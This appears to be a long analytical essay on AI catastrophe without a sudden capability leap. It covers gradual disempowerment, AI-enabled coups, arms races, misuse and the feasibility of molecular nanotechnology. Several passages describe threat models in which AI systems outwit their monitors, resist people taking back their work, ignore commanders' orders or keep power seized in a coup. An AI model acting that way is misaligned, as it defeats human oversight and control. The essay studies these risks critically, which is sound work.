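Culture has also depended on people, because a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them. This limits the harm a bad idea can do. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, so that an ideology could survive even if it destroyed its human followers. They also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture could flourish but lose its influence over the future. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures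 in North America, which have produced remarkable art with the help of modern technology but remain marginal in the countries around them.

People usually expect these institutions to correct one another. If companies stopped paying workers, for example, voters could demand that the state share out the profits. But companies can also influence voters and the state. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to shape both laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with far more money. Each success would make the next one easier, because a company that had persuaded people to accept automated government could sell more AI to governments and spend the profits on more persuasion.

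A remedy in one area might also worsen problems in another. If the state supported everyone, people would depend completely on the state instead of on employers.

### A government that lives on AI

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on workers' wages and spending and $20 billion from companies. A year-long strike by half the workforce would cost it $40 billion, or 40% of its revenue. A $5 billion school programme that raised workers' tax payments by a tenth would bring in an extra $8 billion, more than it cost.

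Now suppose AI does most of the work. The government collects $200 billion, $190 billion from AI companies and $10 billion from people's work. The same strike would cost the government 2.5% of its revenue. The same school programme would bring in $1 billion, for a net loss of $4 billion. The government could afford the schools more easily than before, but it would no longer have a financial reason to pay for them. People could lose most of their bargaining power even if they were better off than ever.

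Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. They cite a 1987 book on Arab countries edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. The theory is that people who pay no taxes make fewer political demands, while the government can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Saudi Arabia and Qatar roughly fit this, since both provide generous public services to citizens who have little say in government.

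The wider evidence is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not tend to become less democratic as their oil income grew. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it still is. Oil money may therefore help rulers stay in power if they already face few checks, without destroying democracies that work well.

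This is moderately reassuring for countries that are democracies when AI arrives. But oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, whereas an automated state might not. AI companies can also lobby the government or threaten to leave the country, which isn't true of oil reserves. If governments listen to the people who pay for them, a government funded by AI might listen mostly to AI companies.

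People can be needed without having power. Qatar depends heavily on migrant workers, who can't vote, and slave owners depended on the people they enslaved. By contrast, few pensioners in rich democracies could hurt the economy by going on strike, yet governments spend a great deal on them because they vote. Pensioners are also the parents of today's workers, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so a society in which almost nobody worked might treat people differently. Still, the example shows that voting can protect people whose labour the state no longer needs.

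### How capable would the AI have to be?

The accounts require quite different abilities and lead to different endpoints.

| Account | What AI would have to do | Endpoint | Step that most needs support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, on measurable goals | Outdo human reasoning in persuasion, business and government | Permanent disempowerment | People can't use AI to correct the damage |
| Christiano, on influence-seekers | Run vital institutions and outwit those who monitor it | Permanent disempowerment, possibly through violence | Many systems turn against people in the same crisis |
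| Critch | Run a complete industrial economy, including robots | Extinction | The companies stop serving their owners |
| Kasirzadeh | Cause or worsen many separate harms | Irreversible collapse | Survivors never rebuild |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Do nearly all human work more cheaply | Permanent disempowerment, possibly extinction | People fail to protect their influence in other ways |

Kasirzadeh's account requires the least AI capability. Separate systems could cause the harms in her scenario, and none would have to match a person at most mental work. Kulveit and colleagues' account requires more, but AI about as good as a skilled worker could be enough if it were much cheaper and had capable robots. So neither account requires superintelligence. Christiano's scenario is harder to reconcile with human-level AI, because its influence-seeking systems have to stay ahead of the people and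 machines looking for them.

Replacing nearly all human labour is still a very large assumption, although it requires no new physics. Machines would have to mend pipes and nurse the sick as well as write reports. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before it is complete. While some essential work still requires people, those who can do it may become more valuable than ever. The bottlenecks that Thorstad expects to slow AI would then protect human influence too.

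A gradual scenario could also unfold quickly. Christiano said in the discussion of his post that people might have only about a year between losing control and an AI takeover, because he expected very rapid progress to follow. In 2024 Critch gave a personal estimate of about 50% that humanity would gradually hand over control to AI and die out as a result. As Kulveit and colleagues quote him, he thought most of that risk fell between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Both men thought losing control step by step could be dangerous without a leap in capability, but Christiano's forecast included one.

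### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks these accounts portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he focuses on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues, accusing both of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He says they describe how one problem makes another worse but leave out the reactions that could slow the process down.

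There are many precedents for the resistance to AI that Jedlička expects. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the early 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against AI development, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit its use. Jedlička expects two political camps to form, with people whose income depends on AI defending it and people who have lost their jobs or independence opposing it. The second group might include many highly educated professionals, who know how to organise.

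He also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. Early decisions can also have lasting effects. In 1846, Britain chose a standard track width to settle a conflict between railway companies, and trains have run on it ever since. A country that decided early to keep people in certain jobs might remain different for a long time.

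Jedlička mainly proposes separating the technological singularity, a supposed threshold in AI development, from a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations about AI become strong enough to change how it develops. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Predictions about AI could instead prevent the predicted outcome by frightening people into stopping it. Society might then change abruptly before the technology did.

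The accounts he criticises contain more resistance than he suggests. In one version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments would have to fight a civil war to do it. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, and some countries that "really put on the brakes" but then fall behind economically and militarily. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots, and she says resistance to surveillance can lead governments to increase it. She also allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but think automated policing could defeat it. They also propose ways to protect human influence, which implies that they don't think the outcome is inevitable.

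Jedlička has found a real weakness in these accounts, which seldom show why resistance would fail. Whether countries that slowed down would fall behind depends on how much they lost by it and whether others joined them. But his evidence that people resist new machines is stronger than his evidence that they can stop them. He admits that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Some of his other examples could support either side. He describes an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. People who love their AI companions might fight any attempt to restrict them, and a country's dependence on AI could become as hard to reverse as its choice of railway track.

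Much of this disagreement may depend on timing. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI while the studios still needed them. People can resist most effectively when employers and governments depend on them, but at that stage the danger is uncertain and the benefits are easy to see. By the time the danger is obvious, strikes may no longer work. If Jedlička is right that fear of the future can move people to act early, such fear would be a safeguard. He doesn't claim it would always work, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years, or that humanity could lose control permanently.

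### Would aligned AI prevent it?

An AI that faithfully serves its owner might still help weaken people in general. Suppose every company asks its AI to cut costs, and every AI does so by replacing workers. Each system has done what its owner wanted, but together they have removed most people's wages. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough.

The obvious reply is that aligned AI would be very good at spotting the problem. It could warn people that they were about to lose their influence and help them negotiate an agreement to prevent it. An aligned company could also be fully automated, trade as quickly and reinvest as much as its rivals, while keeping its wealth for human owners to use later, so it is hard to see why competition would destroy it.

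Competition would hurt a company that cares for people only if that care slowed its growth. Suppose a ruthless company grows by 20% a year, and an equally large company that spends part of its income on people grows by 18%. The ruthless company would be 2.3 times as large after 50 years and 29 times as large after 200. A law that made both companies spend the same amount on people would remove the difference, but every major country would have to pass and enforce it.

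Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI profits, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI representatives to defend their interests. They warn that the more such rules cost, the more companies will try to avoid them, and that countries without such rules could become the most powerful. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. That seems too pessimistic if AI makes countries so rich that they can easily afford slightly slower growth, but more plausible if countries fear that a rival will turn its extra growth into military power.

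Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of the landowners' descendants remained comfortable, and losing economic dominance is much less serious than having no say in the future.

### What would make the loss permanent?

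People can depend completely on a technology and still control it. No modern country could give up electricity without disaster, but electricity cannot resist government control. Dependence alone makes a change hard to reverse, but not impossible.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done. The AIs would be doing almost everything in the world, and they would oppose people taking the work back and be powerful enough to prevent it. This assumes that the AIs want to keep their positions. If they were willing to stand down, people could still take the work back, though the transition would be slow and costly.

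Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest governments of the past depended on people, and that societies which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A fully automated state could keep going without people. Its leaders might not discover they had lost control until they tried to use it. Christiano describes military commanders whose machines ignore an order, and who then find that the machines they send to deal with the problem ignore them too.

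The loss of control would therefore be permanent only if automated systems could maintain themselves and would resist or disregard attempts to change them. It would also have to be worldwide. One commenter on Christiano's post imagined a future in which AI had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI, including its army, remained under human control. People in Japan would still have a future of their own if their neighbours left them alone.

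Most people could also lose their influence for good if perfectly obedient machines took orders from only a few owners or officials. Those few could still change course, so the outcome would depend on how they used their power.

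## Catastrophe through human misuse, rivalry and concentrated power

An AI that follows orders can still help cause a catastrophe if the person giving them wants one or is willing to risk one. In Carlsmith's argument, the AI itself makes plans and understands how power works. People can do both, so a president, a general or a terrorist could make the strategic decisions and use AI for work that would otherwise take thousands of helpers.

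This version of the argument doesn't require AI with goals of its own. It may still require superhuman AI, in which case it depends on the leap as much as the story of Sable does. Without the leap, it has to rely on AI that is only about as good as the people it replaces, but cheaper, more numerous or more obedient.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an early survey by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, sorts these dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. Only the last requires an AI to act against its users' wishes. The categories overlap, and Sienicki and Sienicki treat competition mostly as something that makes other dangers worse, for example by pushing companies to cut their testing short.

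### Coups without soldiers

Coups often fail because people refuse to carry them out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. An elite KGB unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed after three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to act, and lawmakers voted down the decree within hours.

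Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection, because a small group could seize a state without help from soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI would also free dictators from the dependence on human soldiers that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The research organisation Forethought describes several ways a coup could begin. A head of government could use automated forces to stay in office, which is known as a self-coup. An insider could hide instructions in a military system, or attackers could hack it. A company could also build its own army. Forethought connects this last route to factories that multiply extremely fast, so it depends on a leap in industrial capacity. A self-coup needs much less, because the ruler already commands the forces and only has to be sure they will obey.

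AI could help plotters long before it could replace an army. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plot with 200 members has only a 13% chance of staying secret, but if AI does the work of 180 of them, the chance rises to 82%. The AI would only have to match the people it replaced at planning, watching opponents and writing orders, and not reveal the plot.

Replacing soldiers is harder. Forethought compares the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's, though it expects them to improve quickly. Armed drones can kill people, but they can't yet search a parliament building room by room or guard hundreds of prisoners. A ruler would therefore need some human forces for now, but he might need far fewer than before, and could choose them more carefully and pay them better.

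People can also design how obedient an AI is. Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and a parliament could require several officials to approve any use of force inside the country. AI soldiers might then be safer than human ones, since nobody could bribe or frighten them. But human soldiers decide individually, whereas thousands of copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so a flaw in that model's training could remove every refusal at once.

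A coup by people could also turn into a takeover by AI. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep the AI under control in the meantime. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. The commenter added that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, this would at least be evidence that alignment was working.

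### Rivals who can't afford to wait

People may hand over decisions to AI before it is reliable because they fear a rival will do so first. Suppose two countries compete to automate their air defences, and the winner gains an advantage worth 100 points. If both are equally careful, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins nine times out of ten, but a winner that rushed has a 30% chance of a disaster that destroys the advantage.

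Two careful countries can each expect 50 points. If only one rushes, it can expect 63 and the other 10. If both rush, each can expect 35. Each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and both do worse than if they had been careful.

This changes if a disaster takes a further 100 points from each country. Against a careful rival, a country then scores only 36 by rushing but 50 by being careful. It still does better to rush if its rival rushes, scoring 5 points instead of losing 17. Fear of disaster is enough to keep both countries careful only if each can trust the other to be careful or check that it is.

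Real governments don't know these numbers. Sienicki and Sienicki cite game-theoretic models and experiments by Domingos and Han (2026) on how competitors choose between safer and less safe ways of developing technology, but warn that the results apply to real projects only if the conditions are similar. They also point out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since customers may prefer reliable systems and companies may have to pay for the damage they cause.

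Rivalry matters especially when testing is slow. If an army receives new targeting software every two months and needs six months to test each version, it must either use untested software or fall behind. Sienicki and Sienicki call this mismatch "control lag". It becomes dangerous when commanders think they can't wait for the tests to finish. Otherwise, the army can keep using the old version until they do.

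In war, the pressure to automate comes largely from the need to act quickly. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. A government that thinks its rival's machines will act within seconds may not give an officer time to make such a judgement. But AI that analysed the satellite data better might not have raised the alarm.

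Automated systems can also react to one another in ways nobody intended. Chin describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading programs. American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value, then rebounded, within half an hour. None of the programs was close to human intelligence. Chin uses the crash to illustrate a gradual loss of control, since traders had spent years automating the market before it failed in minutes. Unlike a missile strike on a city, the crash was reversible, because people could buy the shares back.

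A race to develop AI could lead to war even if no army let AI make decisions. Chin compares the race to the Cold War, when the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union made local wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense. Forethought gives a more specific mechanism, in which one nuclear power is about to build an effective missile defence. The defence would let that power attack without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might feel pressure to strike before it was finished.

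Rivalry could therefore plausibly lead to a terrible war even with quite limited AI. Extinction is much less plausible, since RAND researchers judged that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with nuclear weapons or a pandemic would be immensely difficult. Survivors of a war would also have a strong reason to remove AI from the chain of command.

### Help for people who want to kill

Very few people want to commit mass murder, and most of those who do lack the skill. Suppose one person in 10 million would do it if they could, or about 800 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to intent, we should expect 0.08 people to have both. If an AI no better than an existing expert gives the skill to one person in 100, we should expect eight, even if nobody has become more violent.

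Sienicki and Sienicki say that studies of how much skill AI adds, known as "uplift", should compare people who use AI with similar people who use ordinary sources and tools. They also warn that better answers to written questions don't show that someone could do the work in a laboratory, and the one randomised laboratory trial so far used models from mid-2025. According to Chin, earlier studies had conflicting results on whether language models help much with biological weapons, but combining these models with specialised biological software presents a clearer risk.

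Past attacks suggest that knowledge is only one of the obstacles. Chin describes the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the attacker had expert knowledge and access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people. AI might have helped the cult avoid some mistakes, but its members would still have had to make, store and release the gas without getting caught.

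An attack directed by people has weaknesses that defenders can exploit. The attacker has to buy equipment, recruit people and give instructions, all of which leave traces that police already know how to look for. Developers can check who uses their most dangerous models, and laboratories can check who orders their materials. These defences don't depend on solving the alignment problem, and they would still be needed if it were solved, because a perfectly obedient system would also help a murderer.

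Forethought considers much worse weapons, including diseases designed to kill nearly everyone they infect and swarms of insect-sized drones. It expects them to come from a burst of technological progress driven by AI, so they belong to the version of the argument that assumes a leap. Without a leap, misuse could still cause a disaster larger than any past terrorist attack. It is harder to see how misuse could cause extinction, because the attackers would have to reach every isolated community and no hostile AI would hunt for survivors afterward.

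### A separate argument for each step

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest checking whether a story of this kind reaches an existential catastrophe by dividing it into steps. In a sudden disaster, an initial failure or misuse has serious effects, which spread widely. Attempts to stop them fail, causing a catastrophe for the whole of civilisation. People then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need, and the loss becomes permanent. Some steps may happen together or in a different order, but each needs its own evidence. For example, showing that AI could shut down one hospital doesn't show that it could shut down every hospital, or that nobody could reopen them.

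They also describe a slower path to permanent disempowerment, with no disaster in it, on which people lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. In simplified notation, the total risk is

*p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*,

where *p* is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, *Q* is the chance of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment if that catastrophe happens, and *r* is the chance of reaching one of those three endpoints without it. To take invented numbers, if *p* is 20%, *Q* is 95% and *r* is 2%, the total is 3%. Most of the risk in this example comes from futures in which no great disaster ever happens.

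The formula also helps avoid the mistake of assuming that a lower chance of recovery means a higher total risk. Suppose better safeguards cut *p* from 20% to 5%, but mostly prevent catastrophes from which people would have recovered anyway. *Q*, the chance of recovery, might fall to 84%, yet the total risk would drop slightly, from 3% to 2.8%.

In their conceptual preprint from October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these probabilities or predict that AI will eliminate humanity. They answer the objection that superintelligence is required by saying that AI can have great influence without outperforming people at everything. It may be very good at one dangerous task, control something important, or be so widely used that many institutions make the same mistake at once. But they accept that this doesn't show that moderately capable AI could cause an existential catastrophe.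 Anyone making that stronger claim still has to describe a complete route to one, including why people couldn't recover.

### How far could a coup go?

A president who loses an election in a large democracy could use automated police, drones and surveillance to stay in power. This scenario follows the slower path because it doesn't require a great disaster.

| Step | What has to happen | What could stop or reverse it |
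|---|---|---|
| Handing over authority | The state automates enough of its forces that human refusal no longer decides the outcome | Laws that keep people in key posts |
| Seizing power | The machines obey an unlawful order | Training that makes them refuse, or a second official who must approve |
| Governing the country | Courts, regions, banks and power stations keep working for the president | Strikes, local governments, refusal by civil servants |
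| Staying in power | The regime survives crises, quarrels and the president's death | Rivals inside the regime, elections, a revolt |
| Closing off the future | No free country remains that could help, or the regime outlasts them all | Other countries |

None of the first three steps requires a superintelligence, but all of them require machines that can do a great deal of ordinary human work. Seizing a capital is much easier than running a country. In March 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of government. Civil servants refused to cooperate, workers held a general strike, and Kapp gave up after four days. To succeed without their cooperation, a coup leader today would need AI that could run the ministries and power stations as well as guard them.

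Even a successful coup can usually be undone. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule and began 17 years of military dictatorship. The new regime killed thousands of people and tortured tens of thousands. The dictatorship ended after General Augusto Pinochet lost a 1988 referendum on staying in power and other members of the ruling junta refused to help him overturn the result. Pinochet might have stayed in power if machines that obeyed him had replaced those officers.

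Automation would therefore do most to make a coup permanent after the regime has taken power and has to keep it. Forethought argues that a ruler could copy loyal AI supporters unchanged from one generation to the next. This would prevent disloyalty among the machines, but it wouldn't settle who should command them after the ruler died. His children or generals might fight for control of the machines, and the winner might want a different kind of country.

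Even a small chance of falling each year makes a regime unlikely to be permanent. A regime with a 2% annual chance of falling has only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. If automation cuts the annual chance to 0.1%, the regime has a 95% chance of lasting 50 years, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand. The difference between 50 years and a thousand matters a great deal for humanity's long-term future, though it hardly matters to people alive at the time.

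A coup in one country, however brutal, would be a grave harm but not doom, because humanity could recover from it. It would be doom if the regime came to control the whole world and nobody could ever remove it, even if everyone survived and lived in comfort. But to conquer or outgrow every other country, the regime would probably need a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's account of how one country could get so far ahead starts from an intelligence explosion, so going from a national coup to world control again depends on a leap in AI capabilities.

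A similar result could come about without it if rulers in most of the powerful countries each seized power with much the same technology, leaving no free country strong enough to help the others. These rulers would still have reasons to weaken one another, perhaps by supporting exiles or sabotaging a neighbour's machines. But they might agree to leave each other alone, and Forethought suggests that AI could one day enforce such a treaty indefinitely, even if every signatory came to regret it.

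## Whether faster thinking could quickly yield molecular machines

In the standard argument for AI doom, a superintelligence soon invents something people can't counter, and the usual example is molecular nanotechnology. Nobody has time to respond, whereas somebody usually does in a coup, a war or a slow loss of control.

Scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether such molecular machines are possible. How long they would take to develop matters just as much to the case for doom, because if even the cleverest AI needed thirty years of laboratory work, people would have that long to notice it.

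### Drexler's proposal

The idea goes back to a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined factories building smaller factories, until the smallest could make products with every atom in its place. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed it in a 1981 paper, the popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which was based on his doctoral thesis.

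Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random, under conditions that favour the reaction they want. Drexler proposed using tiny mechanical arms to bring reactive molecules together at exactly the right spot, a method known as mechanosynthesis. Each arm would carry a reactive molecule, rather than grip single atoms, and press it against the workpiece, leaving one or more atoms behind. Enough of these steps would build a complete machine, which could be another set of arms.

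Such a factory would be extremely productive because its small parts would work quickly. Drexler calculated that moving parts a million times smaller would work a million times as fast, and so produce a million times as much for their weight. If an ordinary factory makes its own weight in products in a year, the tiny version would do so in about half a minute.

*Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", microscopic robots that could copy themselves. By 2003 Drexler was instead describing a desktop factory with conveyors and computers inside it and no free-roaming robots. Such a factory can't spread around the world by itself, because somebody has to supply it with power and ingredients. A reader could think such a factory is possible and still doubt that the swarms of free-living machines in stories about human extinction are.

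### The chemists' objections

For *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990) took Drexler's ideas to chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Robert Silby objected that Drexler treated molecules as rigid parts, whereas real molecules vibrate and bend. Drexler replied in the same magazine that every machine vibrates and bends, and that he had calculated how much his machines' arms would shake from heat.

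Garfinkel thought an arm would have trouble releasing an atom. A lone atom sticks to almost anything, so it is easy to pick up but takes a lot of energy to put down. Proteins handle larger fragments instead, and each protein fits only one or two kinds. Drexler answered that the arms would hold interchangeable tools, and that a few tools could make many different products through long sequences of simple steps. Garfinkel replied that this only restated the question of how so few tools could make so many things.

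Another MIT chemist, Rick Danheiser, thought that some of the rings of atoms in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer couldn't exist. Drexler said that these rings are unstable mostly because they react with one another, and that a machine could keep them apart. The rings may survive there, but only if no stray molecule ever gets in. Garfinkel saw that the argument could go on forever, since Drexler could answer any successful objection by proposing a different arrangement of atoms. Yudkowsky's "lower-bound" argument is hard to refute for much the same reason.

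James Nowick, who was finishing a doctorate in chemistry, complained that Drexler made predictions without producing results. Drexler answered that engineers often study what they can't yet build. In the 1930s, for example, members of the British Interplanetary Society worked out that rockets could reach the Moon.

The most famous exchange came thirteen years later. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced four letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley had argued that a robot would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that neither his machines nor enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things, have such fingers.

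Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they work only in water, where nobody can make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that a machine that worked without water would need chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, because holding the molecules in the right position would be enough to control the reaction. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

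Smalley was wrong to rely so heavily on his claim about water. Industry makes silicon crystals without it, and some enzymes work in other liquids. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but of none who would defend the claim about water. But Smalley's prediction of a short list doesn't depend on that claim. Drexler supported his view with calculations, and nobody had done the experiments that would show how long the list was.

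In the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a committee that reviewed American nanotechnology research reached a similar view. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that many key steps had not been demonstrated. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, efficiency or error rate of molecular factories.

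Even a low error rate matters because errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose one step in 10,000 goes wrong and nothing corrects the mistake. A product that takes 1,000 steps comes out perfect about 90% of the time, but one that takes 100,000 steps comes out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and ordinary factories deal with this problem by checking and sorting their parts, so a molecular factory would have to do the same.

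The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Rockets have since flown to the Moon, but nobody has built a space elevator.

### What cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares give their own case in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They begin with algae, which show that tiny factories can copy themselves. Algae are solar-powered, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and able to copy themselves in less than a day. Each one contains ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and build whatever protein the instructions describe. Proteins can then make other materials, such as bone and wood.

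Algae show that self-replication is possible, but also why it isn't enough to cover the planet. If a single alga weighing a trillionth of a gram and its descendants kept doubling every day, they would outweigh all other life on Earth within four months. Real algae run out of light or nutrients, or something eats them. A self-replicating machine would have to overcome these limits too.

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could do much better than algae because evolution is slow and often loses even useful mutations. A mutation that gives a reproductive advantage *s* in a population of *N* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading to everyone, and doing so takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, the chance is about 6% and the spread takes about 768 generations.

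Evolution also has trouble with changes that help only in combination. If five genes are useless separately and each occurs in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five. This is why the giraffe has a nerve fifteen feet long that runs from its brain down its neck and back up to its throat. The layout made sense in fish, and no single small change would fix it, though an engineer could simply move the nerve.

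Humans have outdone evolution at particular tasks. Aircraft can carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, at more than ten times the speed. But aircraft can't find their own fuel or reproduce. Human machines gain much of their advantage by leaving growth and reproduction to mines and factories. A self-replicating machine would have to do both itself, so it would compete with living things at what they do best.

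Feynman's lecture is evidence that physics can reveal what will be possible long before anyone can build it. He calculated that all the world's books would fit into a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide if each bit took up 100 atoms. He knew this density was possible because DNA stores information even more densely. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the storage element in a modern two-terabyte memory card holds about a fifty-seventh as much information as Feynman's cube and is roughly five times as wide. Storage has become denser, as Feynman expected, but chip companies still haven't reached the density he described after more than sixty years.

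Other calculations describe machines that nobody has come close to building. In 1998 Robert Freitas, who studies medical uses of nanotechnology, designed an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real one of the same volume. He also calculated that self-replicating machines could use up all life on Earth in less than three days. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this estimate rests on both cautious and incautious assumptions, and suggest the true limit could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

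This leaves open how long the first machine would take to develop. Yudkowsky and Soares treat its development as "mostly" a problem for thought, and they "don't expect the experimentation and testing phase has to be all that long". They call this their best guess and say the book's argument doesn't depend on it, just as Sable didn't strictly need molecular machines.

### What happened in the laboratory

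The most direct attempt to build Drexler's machines began in the early 2000s, when Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned to learn to place carbon atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then make many of them at once, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and have factories on sale by 2030.

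Nearly everyone involved worked on theory. One of their papers simulated a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was easy to lower into place, but when it lifted off, it took the atoms with it four times out of five. Garfinkel had expected this sort of trouble. In a later, more advanced simulation, the tool worked every time, so the result depended heavily on the method of calculation. The first paper also found that two of these tools would stick together if they met, which would be a serious problem in a factory with billions of them.

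Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He had criticised Drexler's ideas in a detailed debate in 2004, but he thought they deserved a test. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group in the world had ever seen the individual atoms on the surface they needed, and without a picture nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The team moved to silicon and used the tip of a microscope to flip atoms back and forth like a switch. The collaboration faded away in the early 2010s without putting any carbon atoms on diamond.

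The project was small and had much less money than its researchers wanted, so its failure doesn't show that the machines are impossible. A superintelligence that had read every paper on diamond surfaces might also have foreseen the problem. But the theorists had spent years designing tools for a surface that almost nobody could see, which suggests that a plan that works on paper can easily fail because of something the calculations left out.

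Neighbouring fields have done better. In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials with individual xenon atoms. A British team has built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down somewhere else, although changes in acidity, rather than a motor, drive it. Chemists have raced molecular cars at up to 300 billionths of a metre per hour, a speed at which crossing the width of a finger would take about eight years.

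In 2023 a computational physicist who had reviewed this record guessed that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all. AI might change that pace, so the guess is most useful as a starting point for asking how much AI could speed up the work.

### Flesh and diamond

Yudkowsky often explains the promise of artificial machines by asking why flesh is weaker than diamond. Strong bonds join every carbon atom in diamond to its neighbours. The atoms along a protein chain have strong bonds too, but the chain folds up and keeps its shape mostly through much weaker forces, which he compares to static cling. Because a structure breaks at its weakest joint, these forces limit the strength of flesh. On this view, machines with strong bonds throughout could easily cut through living cells.

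The blogger bhauth answers Yudkowsky in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. The strength of an object large enough to hold depends less on its chemical bonds than on how cracks spread through it. Spider silk can be stronger than steel of the same thickness, and wood fibres can be stronger than steel of the same weight. But thin films of artificial diamond have broken under much less force than good carbon fibre can bear.

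Yudkowsky has made some concessions. He had already accepted that the individual bonds in bone are about as strong as those in diamond, and when a reader told him that diamond shatters more easily than bone, he said he hadn't expected it. The book's supplement now mentions that diamond is fragile. Other readers defended his broader point, noting that some artificial diamonds with a finer internal structure are tougher than bone. One physicist thought the best possible material would outperform anything in biology, but by less than a factor of ten rather than the factor of a hundred or so that separates the bonds.

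Whether anything microscopic could make diamond at all matters more. Yudkowsky has suggested that animals lack diamond bones because evolution would have to make perhaps three changes at once. According to bhauth, the obstacle is chemical, because adding carbon to diamond requires molecules so reactive that an enzyme couldn't control them, and producing those molecules takes extreme conditions that only a large container can hold. Bones consist of calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. A reader who first thought enzymes might make diamond came to agree that it would be very hard, though he could still imagine a few routes.

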